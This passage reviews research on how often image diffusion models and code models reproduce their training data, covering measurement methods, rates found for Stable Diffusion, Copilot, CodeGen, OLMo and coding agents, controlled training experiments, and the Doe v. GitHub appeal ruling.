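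The counts for the other models are harder to compare. Webster tried at most 500 prompts on DeepFloyd IF and only about 100 on Midjourney, which he had to operate by hand through a chat service. All these prompts had already worked well on Stable Diffusion 1, so the search would have missed pictures that only the other models had memorized. (Webster is also inconsistent about Stable Diffusion 2, since he writes elsewhere in the paper that he found no exact copies from it.)

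Still, the models trained on deduplicated data produced mostly template copies. Webster attributes this to deduplication software comparing whole images. Two hundred pictures of one room with two hundred different carpets may not count as duplicates, although most of each picture is the same. Template copies had relatively few duplicates when he counted in the usual way.

Stable Diffusion 2 makes fewer exact copies of training images than Stable Diffusion 1. Its developers deduplicated the training data, but they also made other changes, including a new text encoder. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (Kim and No, 2026) concludes that the encoder, not deduplication, is the main reason version 2.1 makes so few exact copies. Version 1.4 extends every short caption to 77 tokens by repeating the marker that ends the text. The encoder's output for that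 marker summarises the whole caption, so the image model receives nearly the same summary dozens of times. Version 2.1 fills the space with a neutral token instead. When Kim and No made a similar substitution in version 1.4 while generating images, most of the copying stopped. This shows that 1.4 relies on the repeated summary to retrieve a memorized picture. It doesn't show how much 1.4 would have memorized from deduplicated data, so both changes may have helped.

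### Copies from everyday phrases

Both Webster and Carlini's team used captions from the training data, which few users would type. Yarkoni and colleagues asked whether ordinary phrases could also produce copies. They reasoned that online shops that print designs to order are a rich source of templates. Such a shop photographs a model in a plain T-shirt once, and its software pastes thousands of designs onto that photograph. In the captions, the description of the design changes but the product name stays the same, so the repeated words accompany the repeated part of the picture.

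The team collected 108 product names from shopping sites, such as "Area Rug", and put a description like "Floral" or "Galaxy" in front of each. They generated 11,400 images with Stable Diffusion 1.4, looked for repeated elements, and traced many of them to pictures on the shops' websites. Forty-three of the product names produced at least one template, and the team identified 67 templates in all. The prompt "Abstract Art Unisex T-Shirt" produced a picture of a real person whom the team could identify by name, even though the prompt doesn't mention a person, unlike "Ann Graham Lotz", which names the woman in the photograph.

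The team judged these copies by eye, so it checked its assessments with 70 volunteers. Each saw a source picture beside two generated ones and said which, if either, contained copied elements. Their answers largely agreed with the team's. Some outputs combined several sources, such as a tattoo from one photograph and the hair from another. Each borrowed part may be a near-exact copy even when the whole image is not.

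### Copied foregrounds and backgrounds

A copied backdrop usually matters less than a copied face or artwork, but a single similarity score for the whole image does not distinguish them. In *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Di, Lu and colleagues (2026) used software to separate each image's main subject from its background, then measured the similarity of each part by brightness, contrast and structure at several scales. An output counts as a whole-image copy if the full pictures match, and otherwise as a foreground copy, a background copy or no copy.

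They applied this to 500 prompts that Webster had published as likely to trigger copying in Stable Diffusion 1, and compared each output with 498 of the corresponding training images. Many prompts gave a copy from some random starts and a new image from others, or matched different training images on different attempts. Over 20 attempts, one prompt's outputs could match as many as 17 training images. That number probably overstates how many distinct pictures one prompt can retrieve, because the set includes groups of near-identical catalogue photographs, and slight variations on a single template could match many of them.

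Scoring whole-image copies separately from copied foregrounds is most useful for judging remedies. Di and colleagues tested several methods that alter the model's parameters. Most of them removed over 90% of whole-image copies, but copied foregrounds often remained, so these remedies would have seemed nearly complete if only whole copies had been counted.

### How often ordinary users get copies

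To estimate how often copies appear in normal use, Somepalli and colleagues drew 100,000 prompts at random from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts that people had typed into Stable Diffusion. They generated images with version 2.1 and searched the training data for each image's closest match. About 1.2% of the images had an SSCD similarity above 0.5 to that match.

Some prompts, such as "Jake Gyllenhaal", named what the user got. With others, the user could hardly have predicted the result. A user who asked for a "flower made of fire" on a black background in the style of the illustrator Artgerm would have received an image closely matching another artist's picture of orchids.

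The 1.2% figure could be too low or too high. The team searched only about 400 million images, roughly 40% of the training data, and SSCD misses some copies, so the real rate may be higher. But some of the 1,200 matches were false, because the two images scored as similar only for sharing a very simple texture. The team shows examples of these errors but does not subtract them from the total.

Ordinary prompts on a deduplicated model gave copies 1.2% of the time, while Carlini and colleagues found copies for only 0.03% of the most duplicated captions on an older model. Most of the difference probably comes from what each team counted as a copy. Carlini and colleagues required almost the whole picture to match pixel by pixel and to recur at least ten times. The other test needed only one output with a similarity of 0.5, which can indicate a copy of just one object. An earlier study by Somepalli's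 group, as Yarkoni and colleagues summarise it, used this looser kind of test on 9,000 captions from the training data and found 170 copies, or 1.9%. Training captions and real user prompts therefore gave fairly similar rates under similar measures, though on different versions of the model.

Yarkoni and colleagues also searched real prompts for their product names. They found them in 818 of 1.8 million Stable Diffusion prompts, about one in 2,200, and in 12,706 of 7.13 million Midjourney prompts. They ran 35 of the shortest prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and 15 produced a known template. This shows that people type such prompts without trying to extract anything, but 15 in 35 is not the rate for users in general, because the team picked short prompts that already contained a risky phrase.

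### Newer models

Copying appears much weaker in Stable Diffusion 3, which replaced the older network design with a transformer, the architecture that language models use. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (Lian, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested it on Webster's 500 prompts and compared the results with the original training images. Only 32 prompts passed an SSCD similarity of 0.30, well below the usual mark of 0.5, and those 32 averaged 0.337. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou, 2026) ran the same test and found 39, also with an average of 0.337.

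For comparison, Zhao and colleagues report averages over all 500 prompts of 0.524 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.333 for version 2.0. The few worst prompts on version 3 score about the same as the average prompt on version 2.0. That is still higher than the similarity of about 0.07 for ordinary captions that the older models had not memorized. A score near 0.34 could mean that the output reproduces some part of the training image, or only that both pictures show the same kind of object in the same arrangement.

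Di and colleagues likewise saw little copying when they generated 2,500 images with Stable Diffusion 3. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) describes near-exact copies as rare and hard to elicit even from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and earlier versions, and used only about 25 such copies in its tests.

All the Stable Diffusion 3 figures depend on a list of 500 prompts that Webster chose because they exposed copying in version 1. However, he labelled only 345 of them as producing copies, and Kim and No found that some of the 500 produce copies only from particular random starts. Zhao and colleagues and Di and colleagues both raise the problem that a model with different training data could copy nothing on these prompts and still have memorized other pictures under other captions. The low scores are good evidence that version 3 no longer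 holds most of the pictures that version 1 memorized, but weak evidence about how much it has memorized in total.

Yarkoni and colleagues tried their product phrases on three newer models: Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Black Forest Labs' FLUX Schnell and Midjourney 6.1. They found some template copies in each, though fewer than in the older models, and they give examples but no rates. Stable Diffusion 3.5 no longer reproduced a beach-towel advertisement that version 1.4 had copied, but its output still contained a person in a recognisable pose from the original. The team recognised the pose only because they already knew the template from the older model. The phrases also came from tests on version 1.4, so they have the same weakness as Webster's list.

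Midjourney does not disclose its training data, so researchers can match an output to a picture on the web, but they can't count that picture's duplicates or look up its caption in the training set. Kim and No wrote in 2026 that researchers had not yet systematically examined Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX for memorization. Without a new search like the one Carlini and colleagues ran on Stable Diffusion 1.4, researchers can't tell from the existing tests whether a model copies less or copies different pictures.

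## Code assistants in use and under test

There is one direct record of how often code assistants give ordinary users copied training code. In 2021, GitHub searched for such code in the suggestions that nearly 300 employees had received while using Copilot in their daily work during its early development.

### Copilot's suggestions to GitHub's own staff

The study covered 453,780 Python suggestions made up to 7 May 2021, over 396 user weeks. A user week is a calendar week in which one person used Copilot on Python code. Software compared each suggestion with the training code and kept it if the two shared a run of at least 60 "words". Each bracket and punctuation mark counted as a word, and spacing did not count. An average line has about ten such words, so the threshold was roughly six lines. Code the user had already typed also counted towards the run, because Copilot might have helped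 to write it.

This left 473 suggestions. Many were repeats, because Copilot often offers nearly the same code again after the user types another line. Removing them left 185. GitHub sorted these by hand and set aside 144 that were long repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the prime numbers or the Greek alphabet, or code that almost any programmer would write the same way. The remaining 41, which GitHub called recitations, amount to about one for every ten user weeks (95% confidence interval 7 to 13 weeks).

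The 473 matches made up 0.10% of all suggestions, which is the figure people often quote as the share of Copilot's suggestions that are copies, but they include repeats, alphabets and boilerplate. The 41 recitations made up 0.009%, counting each one only once, however often Copilot offered it. GitHub estimated that about 17% of all matches would be recitations, which implies about 80 of the 473 with repeats included, or 0.018% of suggestions. Users in the trial each received about 1,150 suggestions a week, so at a rate of 0.1% they would have received more than one recitation a week.

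All 41 recitations occurred in at least ten files of the training code, and 35 occurred in more than a hundred. Copilot was trained on each file only once, so a passage could be repeated in training only if different files contained it. In one case, Copilot suggested starting an empty file with the GNU General Public License, which had appeared more than 700,000 times in training. These results are better evidence about duplication than Carlini and colleagues' search of Stable Diffusion, because GitHub did not select duplicated code in advance. But programmers also most often set out to write the passages that occur in hundreds of files, so Copilot has more occasions to recite them. GitHub also did not count the equally common passages that Copilot never recited.

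The recitations clustered near the start of files, where there is little user code to narrow down what comes next, so Copilot has a good chance of producing the most frequent continuation in its training data. Deeper in a program, the user's own names and structure rule out most of the continuations found in other code. The one-pixel denoiser with 100 copies of +1 behaved similarly, since the copies had the most influence when noise hid almost everything else. GitHub later changed Copilot to make suggestions only after a file had some minimum content, so the newer version would not have shown some of the 41 recitations.

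The trial covered one programming language and an early version of Copilot, used by GitHub's own staff. The search also required exact word matches, so one renamed variable in the middle of a passage could hide a copy. Distinguishing a recitation from an obvious way to write something takes judgement, so GitHub published the matches to let others sort them differently. It also planned to build the search into Copilot to show users where matching code came from.

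### What the first academic tests extracted

Academic researchers worked with open models because they needed to compare outputs with the training data. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models*, studied CodeParrot, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on about 5 million Python files. They prompted it with only a start-of-text marker, collected 20,000 outputs of up to 512 tokens, and searched for passages of six or more lines that were identical to training code. About 57% of the outputs contained at least one such passage, compared with 43% for a 110-million-parameter version trained on the same data. The larger model's outputs contained 40,125 different copied passages.

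The minimum length for a copied passage was about the same as in GitHub's study, so a looser standard doesn't explain why CodeParrot's 57% is so much higher than Copilot's 0.1%. CodeParrot wrote longer outputs and always started from nothing, the condition in which Copilot recited most. Much of what CodeParrot copied is also what programmers put at the top of a file. In a sample of 381 copied passages, 216 included a licence or copyright notice and 129 included import statements, the lines that load other software.

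When the researchers used more realistic prompts, the opening lines of functions from files outside the training set, 304 of 381 sampled passages contained program logic, up from 239. They also found private details in the 20,000 unprompted outputs, including 914 email addresses and 25 keys that matched the training data exactly.

A passage's frequency in the training data correlated strongly with its frequency in CodeParrot's outputs (a rank correlation of 0.804). Yang and colleagues take this as a reason to remove duplicates. But the correlation covers only passages that the model copied at least once. It therefore shows that duplication affects how often a memorized passage comes out, but is weaker evidence about which passages the model memorizes.

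Yang and colleagues also tested two models in practical use, Meta's InCoder and the openly developed StarCoder. They ranked 20,000 outputs from each by a statistical sign of memorization and searched GitHub for the top 100. They found matching code for 81 of InCoder's and 75 of StarCoder's. These figures measure how well the ranking finds copied code, not how often the models copy. One StarCoder output matched a GitHub file except that it had a made-up email address at example.com. StarCoder's developers had replaced email addresses before training, so the output probably came from their cleaned copy of the file. The cleaning had missed the cryptocurrency addresses next to the email address, and the output reproduced them intact.

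Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2024), in *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, measured how model size affects memorisation. They took random 150-token passages from Python files with at least five duplicates on GitHub. They then gave the first 100 tokens of each passage to CodeGen-Mono, a Python model with about 2 billion parameters, and kept 1,000 passages for which it wrote the last 50 tokens exactly. In the test itself, they gave each model only the middle 50 tokens and asked for the last 50. The 350-million-parameter version of CodeGen-Mono succeeded on 10% of the passages, the 2-billion version on 30% and the 16-billion version on 47%. Because the test used only passages that the 2-billion version could already complete from a longer prompt, these percentages are not estimates for Python code in general.

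Larger models mostly added to what smaller ones had memorized. The 16-billion-parameter model reproduced 93% of the passages that the smallest one did, but those were only a fifth of all the passages it reproduced. CodeGen-Mono is CodeGen-Multi with extra training on Python, which raised the share of passages the largest model reproduced from 30% to 47%. As they trained on code, the models stopped reproducing some of the ordinary text from their earliest training. A 2-billion-parameter CodeGen reproduced 58% of a set of text passages before it trained on code, 31% after training on several programming languages, and 20% after the extra Python.

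Data-heavy passages, such as dictionaries that pair names with values, were the easiest to extract. Based on the researchers' counts by category, the largest CodeGen-Mono model reproduced 69% of these passages and 44% of those containing ordinary program logic, while the smallest reproduced 38% and 6%. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that a table of arbitrary values offers little to generalise from, so the model can only memorise it. Because the values are arbitrary, the model is also unlikely to have reproduced them by guessing.

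Their comparison of code with natural language is less convincing because the two test sets were built differently. The best text model, Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 73% of its test passages, compared with 47% for the best code model, and the researchers conclude that code models memorize less. But the text passages came from a competition whose organisers had checked that each opening had only one continuation in the training data. The code passages had no such check, so a code model could fail by producing a different continuation that it had also memorized. The two sets were also selected using different models.

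### Predictable code and the matched comparison

The main objection to all these rates is that a capable model can write predictable code that exactly matches a training file without having memorized that file. This problem grows as models improve, so part of CodeGen's rise from 10% to 47% could be due to better prediction rather than more memorization.

*Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) checks for memorization by applying the same test to items from the training data and to similar items that the model can't have seen. A model asked to repeat a passage from its prompt, for instance, does equally well on both, so its success isn't evidence of memorization.

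For less obvious cases, the team turns the comparison into a statistical test. It scores N unseen passages by the probability the model gives them. To allow a false-positive rate of α, it sets the threshold at the Kth highest score, where K is α(N + 1) rounded down. With 5,000 unseen passages and a rate of 1%, K is 50, so a training passage counts as memorized only if it scores above the 50th highest unseen passage.

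If that passage were another unseen one of the same kind, its score would be equally likely to fall at any of the 5,001 places in the combined ranking, so it would land in the top 50 by chance slightly less than 1% of the time. A passage below the threshold may still be memorized, because a different prompt could lead the model to reproduce it.

The researchers tried this on Wikipedia with the open model OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They compared 5,000 passages from entries dated before the training cutoff with 5,000 from later entries, prompting the model with 50 tokens from each. The model reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages, with a false-positive rate of 1.84%. About a quarter of the apparent extractions were therefore attributable to the model's ordinary predictive ability. For 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and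 the 0.04% came from a single later passage that contained text from the training data.

The comparison can also uncover memorization that an ordinary test misses. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code*, which Llama 3.1 70B had trained on, with a book its author published after the training cutoff. By that standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of the older book, but someone with 100,000 attempts per passage could reliably get only 12.3% of it word for word. Some passages counted as memorized were so improbable that sampling them would take many times the age of the universe. The model retains some information about those passages, but the team reserves the term "extractable memorization" for passages that someone could realistically obtain.

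A 50-token match in code is not always reliable evidence of memorization, because code is more repetitive than an encyclopedia. Meeus and colleagues compared models with their earlier checkpoints on the same code. Of the functions in the Python collection, OLMo-3-32B completed 1.6% near-verbatim, but only 0.5% were functions that it copied and its earlier checkpoint did not. Across all the models and languages tested, this stricter rate was between 0.3% and 1.0%. The earlier checkpoint's rate reached 4.3% for Rust functions, but it may have memorized some of them, because its training data also included part of that collection.

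The older rates need different corrections. GitHub's hand-sorting was an informal version of the same comparison, and it removed 78% of the distinct matches. Yang and colleagues made no such comparison, so their 57% includes an unknown amount of predictable code, particularly among the import statements. No model could guess the page of legal text in a licence notice, but CodeParrot had seen those notices in a great many files, so they are poor evidence that it memorizes individual programs. Al-Kaswan and colleagues did not test unseen passages either. Their conclusion that larger models copy more holds up in the matched comparison, where OLMo-3-7B copied up to 50% less than the 32-billion-parameter model trained on the same data.

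Unseen code is harder to find for such a test than unseen encyclopedia entries, because programmers often copy old code into new projects. A file created after the cutoff may therefore contain passages the model trained on. Such passages raise the threshold and make the test more conservative.

### The same logic in different wording

Meeus and colleagues use the term functional memorization for copying what a function does in new wording. The model's function must give the same results as the training function on at least 80% of inputs, and its wording must differ (a BLEU score below 0.75). The definition also includes the matched comparison with the earlier checkpoint, whose attempt must not behave the same way.

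Real functions are difficult to run because most depend on other software. The team's coding agent therefore set up each function's environment, replaced outside services with stand-ins and tried about ten different inputs. It compared return values, errors, printed text and changes to files. The agent reached a usable result for about 90% of the functions.

The team used a language model to pick out functions with distinctive logic that an owner might want to protect. OLMo-3-32B had functionally memorized between 1.0% and 3.4% of these, depending on the programming language. The 7-billion-parameter version had functionally memorized 0.7% to 2.8%, and two older models 0.3% to 0.5%. Text matching missed 92% of the functions that the agent flagged for the 32-billion-parameter model. Of the functions that text matching did flag, 67% did not behave like the originals, since a model can copy a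 long comment and most of a function's lines and still get the calculation wrong.

OLMo-3-32B copied some Python functions near-verbatim and reproduced only the behaviour of others, and the kind of copying evidently went with the kind of repetition. Functions it copied near-verbatim had 4.8 near-duplicates in wording on average, compared with 0.2 for functions it copied in neither way. Functions it reproduced only in behaviour had 0.9 near-duplicates in wording but 83 functions with similar meaning and different text, compared with about 14 for the rest.

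Functional memorization may therefore not always involve a single training item. If 83 functions in the data do much the same thing, a model that writes an 84th may have learned a pattern, as it should. The clearer cases involve arbitrary details, such as hard-coded values for particular cities. The earlier checkpoint is also an imperfect substitute for a model that never saw the function. Meeus and colleagues acknowledge that the later model may do better partly because it had more training overall and is better at programming.

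### Small changes to the prompt

Researchers who can't see the training data need indirect signs of memorization. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) assume that a memorized answer depends on the exact wording of the question. They tested eight open code models on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of programming tasks). For each task, they made five increasingly altered versions by paraphrasing the instructions or giving variables random names. They measured sensitivity as the largest drop in performance from one version to the next, so a model scoring 0.9, 0.85, 0.25 and 0.2 would have a sensitivity of 0.6. They treat high sensitivity as a sign of "memorization advantage", the benefit a model gets from having seen a task before.

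Most models scored below 0.4 on most code-writing benchmarks, but StarCoder scored about 0.8 on APPS, a collection of 10,000 programming exercises. StarCoder's training data did include APPS, so the method found a real case of exposure. The training data also included CodeContest, another of the benchmarks, but StarCoder did not stand out in the same way there. Scores were unexpectedly low on Defects4J and CVEFixes, two benchmarks that many researchers suspect have leaked into training data.

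Neither a high nor a low score is conclusive. Djiré and colleagues point out that a model may fail on a reworded task because it never understood the subject. They also suggest that a model may have seen a heavily duplicated item so often that it tolerates small changes around it. This would hide memorization where duplication makes it most likely. The method is reasonable for finding suspicious benchmarks, but it measures copying poorly because it never checks whether the model can reproduce a training item.

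### Whole projects from current models

Coding agents now write entire projects, so they can copy far more than a function. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Meta, tested 13 models on 186 such tasks, each taken from a public GitHub project. The agent receives a detailed written specification and an empty folder, has no internet access, and succeeds only if its program passes every hidden test.

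To look for copying, the team cut each generated program into overlapping windows of 12 tokens, each about a line long. It then calculated the share of those windows that also occurred in the original project. The table shows the results for eight of the models.

| Model | Tasks solved | Highest overlap on any task | Tasks above 50% overlap | Tasks above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | 98.4% | 30 | 13 |
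| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | 97.8% | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.9% | 98.5% | 24 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 42.3% | 94.5% | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.1% | 91.9% | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% | 14.4% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 36.7% | 30.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.6% | 33.3% | 0 | 0 |

Claude Fable 5 wrote programs that shared more than half their windows with the original on 30 of the 186 tasks (16%). The highest shares for the other five models were between 11% and 32% of windows.

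Ding and colleagues report no comparison with projects the models can't have seen, so the predictability objection applies here too. The specification fixes names and formats that any solution must use, and these will produce some shared windows. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved nearly as many tasks as Claude Fable 5 from the same specifications and never shared more than 14.4%. So there must be many ways to write most of these programs, and a 98% overlap is very hard to explain without memorization. The low figures are less informative, since a model might have memorized the original project and still write its own version, perhaps because later training discouraged copying.

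The overlap is a share of the generated code, and the models generally wrote far fewer lines than the original projects contained, so a high overlap does not mean that the model reproduced the whole project. A short program copied entirely from one part of a project would score 100%.

Copying also brought no clear advantage. Claude Fable 5 solved tasks with more than 50% overlap 0.6 percentage points less often than other tasks, while Opus 5 solved them 9.6 points more often and Opus 4.8 solved them 5.3 points more often. With only 24 to 30 such tasks per model, these differences could easily be due to chance. A program that is mostly right from memory still fails if it lacks one required behaviour.

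These results seem at odds with GitHub's finding that copying happens when the context is thin, since the agents had pages of instructions. But a detailed specification written from an existing project may lead a model to that one program, much as a unique caption singles out one photograph. Copilot's early users mostly got common code because their nearly empty files fitted thousands of programs. Nobody has tested this explanation. The 16% is also not a rate for everyday use, because most people who ask an agent for a program are not describing one that already exists.

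### The ruling in Doe v. GitHub

The main lawsuit over Copilot has so far centred on missing attribution. Several anonymous programmers alleged that Copilot often reproduced their code verbatim and even more often with small changes, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's summary in *Doe 1 v. GitHub, Inc* (2024). In one of their examples, Copilot received the first part of a programmer's file, containing one complete test and the name of the next, and completed the second test exactly as in the original. Two tests in one file are often alike, so this example would need a matched comparison to show memorisation. The programmers argued that leaving out their names and licence terms broke a US law against removing copyright information. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals rejected that claim on 16 September 2026 in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026), although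 it accepted that the programmers faced a substantial risk of harm. Judge Eric Miller held that Copilot creates new works that never contained the information, rather than removing it from an existing copy. The court declined to consider a separate argument about the code used in training because the programmers had not raised it properly. The appeal did not include two claims for breach of contract, and the court did not have to determine how often Copilot copies.

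## Controlled training of image models: duplicates, captions and kinds of image

In a released model, the possible causes of copying often occur together. A picture that appears hundreds of times in the training data often has the same caption each time, and a larger model has often trained for longer too. Researchers can separate these causes by training several models that differ in only one respect. If two networks have the same design and train on the same pictures, but one sees some of them repeatedly, a large difference in copying must come from the repeats. Training Stable Diffusion dozens of times would cost far too much, so these experiments work at a smaller scale, using tiny pictures or giving a finished model some further training.

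### Planted duplicates

López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026), in *From Modes to Memories*, tested duplication by training a 50-million-parameter network on CIFAR-10, with 64 of its 50,000 pictures repeated between 2 and 800 times each. They compared it with a public model of the same design trained on the same pictures without the repeats.

A third of the first model's output (16,605 of 50,000 samples) were copies of the repeated pictures. The repeats made up only about a fifth of its training set, so the model produced them more often than a model that fit the data perfectly would have. Yet it treated pictures that occurred once almost exactly like pictures outside the training set. This supports the idea that a picture's risk of being copied depends on its own share of the training data, and that a model can copy one picture long before it copies the rest.

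### Captions as keys

Somepalli and colleagues had found that Stable Diffusion copies duplicated pictures mainly when their captions are also alike. To follow this up, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1, training the finished model further on a small new set of pictures. One set was Imagenette, which contains photographs from ten categories, and another was 10,000 captioned pictures from LAION. Each run took 100,000 steps of 16 pictures, so the model trained on each LAION picture about 160 times. The team generated 4,000 images from the training captions and found the closest training picture to each. Their copying score is the SSCD similarity that the top 5% of these images exceeded.

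On Imagenette, they varied only the captions:

- every picture had the caption "An image";
- the caption named the category, as in "An image of" followed by the class;
- captioning software called BLIP described each picture;
- each picture had its own random sequence of six tokens.

Copying was lowest with the single shared caption and highest with the descriptions. The random captions were at least as distinctive as the descriptions but led to less copying. Somepalli and colleagues compare a specific caption to a key that retrieves one picture from the model's memory, and conclude that the key works best if it is also related to the picture.

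The model trained on the descriptions had an FID of 17.7, while the other three scored between 39.8 and 47.4 (lower is better). It had learned the whole collection much better, which could account for some of its higher similarity to the training pictures.

The team next made some of the LAION pictures five times as likely to come up during training. Without this duplication, the copying score was 0.638. It rose to 0.663 when each repeat kept its original caption, and fell to 0.576 when the repeats had varied captions. With varied captions, the model trains less on any one pairing of picture and caption.

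Duplication increases copying even when captions vary: when the team gave every picture varied captions, duplication raised the score from 0.420 to 0.470. The model without duplicates that scored 0.576 had only one caption per picture, so its score reflects a difference in captions as well as in duplication. Varied captions reduce copying, and in this experiment they had a larger effect than duplication. But the captions have to differ meaningfully, and BLIP's captions for any one Imagenette picture tended to be very similar. The team acknowledges that duplication with and without varied captions may therefore have been nearly the same on that dataset.

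Naseh, Roh and Houmansadr (2023), in *Memory Triggers*, object that the LAION pictures came from Stable Diffusion's original training data, so fine-tuning might have strengthened existing memories. Somepalli and colleagues had partly anticipated this by showing that the original model scored much lower on the same pictures, so most of the measured copying appeared during fine-tuning. Copying could still have been easier to induce in a model already trained on the pictures. The objection applies less to the experiment with four kinds of caption, because it used Imagenette, which isn't a sample of LAION.

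All these runs may be too small to show how captions and duplicates compare at larger scales. Their relative effects could differ in a model that sees billions of pictures a few times each, rather than 10,000 pictures 160 times each.

### Labels that mean nothing

Gu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, found a much larger effect by training from scratch. They trained a standard diffusion model on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures without labels, and none of the images it generated counted as a copy. They then labelled each picture with its own number, which contained no information about the picture. After 12,000 passes through the data, more than 65% of the images the model generated from these numbers were copies. They counted copies by the same threefold-distance test as Bonnaire and colleagues.

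Labels shared by only a few pictures also greatly increased copying. When all 5,000 training pictures had the same label, about 10% of the output was copied. With 1,000 labels assigned at random, about five pictures to each, more than 90% was copied. With only ten labels, random ones led to about as much copying as the true categories (cat, ship and so on). A label can therefore make copying easier just by dividing the training set into smaller groups. This is consistent with the formula for the best denoiser, in which a unique label leaves only one picture to average over.

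Random captions probably had a weaker effect in the fine-tuning experiment partly because Somepalli and colleagues had kept the text encoder fixed. Its training on ordinary language would not have made six random tokens a convenient code for a photograph. Gu and colleagues instead let the network learn its own representation of every label. When Somepalli's team trained the text encoder as well, copying increased with every kind of caption, especially the descriptive and random ones.

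Training time also differed, at 12,000 passes versus roughly 160. A meaningless label may work as well as a description once the network has had time to learn it, while a description works sooner because the model already connects its words with things in pictures. The two studies' results fit this explanation but don't test it, because Gu and colleagues did not compare their unique numbers with unique descriptions.

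They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on Imagenette, captioning every picture either "a picture" or with the name of its category. With 400 training pictures, the copying rate was 22% with the shared caption and 47% with the category captions. The rates were 2.9% and 10.7% with 1,000 pictures, and 0.06% and 0.21% with 2,000. These results confirm the effect of captions under a stricter test for copies, and show that this kind of copying falls quickly as the training set grows.

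### How many pictures a network can copy

To compare network designs, Gu and colleagues defined effective model memorization as the largest number of training pictures at which at least 90% of the model's outputs are still copies. They estimated it by training the same design on sets of different sizes and finding where the share of copies crossed 90%. A higher value means that the network stays close to the exact solution, which copies training pictures, on a larger dataset. The value depends on the data, network and training procedure together, so it isn't a fixed capacity of the network.

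For their basic network and 32-by-32-pixel pictures, the value was about 1,000. It rose to just over 4,000 when they shrank the pictures to 16 by 16 pixels, and to about 8,000 at 8 by 8. A 16-by-16 picture has a quarter as many pixel values as a 32-by-32 one, so the first two results correspond to roughly the same total amount of image data, about 3 million pixel values. The third corresponds to only half as much, so storage space can't be the whole explanation. More varied pictures were slightly harder to copy, whether the variety came from extra categories or from more breeds of dog.

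These experiments are also relevant to the disagreement about time and capacity. The team trained for the same number of passes at every dataset size, so the model saw each picture equally often. Copying still fell from 92% of the output with 1,000 pictures to 61% with 2,000. Fewer viewings per picture therefore can't explain the drop. Limited capacity could explain it, although the larger set might also need more passes.

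The value depends on where the parameters are as well as how many there are. Making each layer two and a half times as wide raised it from about 1,000 to about 5,000, in a network of 219 million parameters. Adding layers raised it only up to a point. The deepest network had 138 million parameters, but its value was between 1,000 and 2,000, lower than that of some shallower networks. Very deep networks are harder to train, which may be why they fell short of the exact solution.

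Skip connections carry the output of an early layer directly to a late one, bypassing the layers between. The basic network had nine of them, and those joining layers at the full 32-by-32 resolution contributed most to copying. With 1,000 training pictures and only one of these full-resolution links kept, over 90% of the network's outputs were still copies. A near-exact copy needs fine detail, which the full-resolution links carry by the shortest route.

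A second standard design, trained on the same 1,000 pictures, produced copies only about 45% of the time, and changing how the basic network encodes the noise level also reduced copying considerably. Two networks of similar size can therefore copy very different amounts. Comparisons between released models such as Imagen and Stable Diffusion rarely account for these details.

### Diffusion models and GANs

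Nasr and colleagues trained 16 diffusion models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, a collection of tens of thousands of small pictures. Copying is rare in such models, so they generated about a million images in total to look for it. A fixed pixel-distance cutoff was useless because nearly all the closest matches were plain blue skies or green landscapes. They therefore counted an image as a copy only if it was unusually close to one training picture compared with that picture's 50 nearest neighbours. They recovered 1,280 different training pictures, about 2.5% of the collection, without captions or labels.

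They also compared public diffusion models with generative adversarial networks, or GANs, the leading kind of image generator before diffusion models. In a GAN, one network, the generator, turns random noise into a picture in a single step, and another, the discriminator, learns to distinguish generated pictures from training pictures. The generator never receives a training picture as input and learns only from the discriminator's response to its output. A diffusion model, by contrast, is trained to restore the training pictures themselves.

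The table shows how many CIFAR-10 pictures the team recovered from a million images per model.

| Model | Type | FID (lower is better) | Pictures recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI-DDPM | Diffusion | 2.9 | 301 |
| DDPM | Diffusion | 3.2 | 232 |
| StyleGAN-ADA | GAN | 2.9 | 150 |
| DiffBigGAN | GAN | 4.6 | 57 |
| E2GAN | GAN | 11.3 | 95 |
| NDA | GAN | 12.6 | 70 |
| WGAN-ALP | GAN | 13.0 | 49 |

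The better diffusion model reproduced twice as many pictures as the best GAN at the same image quality. The team concludes that better models memorize more. The models at the top and bottom of the table fit that pattern, but DiffBigGAN has much better quality than E2GAN and copied fewer pictures. The seven models also differ in design and training, so the table shows an association but can't isolate the effect of quality.

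The team also ran a membership test on diffusion models during training. The test uses a model's loss on a picture to infer whether the picture was in the training set. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the share of training pictures it correctly identified rose from 7% to nearly 100% as the model's FID, a measure of image quality, improved. But quality and training time increased together, and longer training gives a model more opportunity to memorize whether or not its pictures improve.

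Duplicates may account for some of the recovered pictures. López Amado and colleagues searched 300,000 samples from a public OpenAI model, apparently of the same kind as the one in the table, and found no more copies of training pictures than chance resemblance would produce. They report that the pictures other searches had recovered from this model belonged to groups of near-duplicates in CIFAR-10. However, Nasr and colleagues had tried to exclude duplicates from their count, and a model they trained on deduplicated data still reproduced hundreds of pictures. Near-duplicates are therefore unlikely to be the full explanation, although duplicates are hard to distinguish from similar pictures at 32 by 32 pixels.

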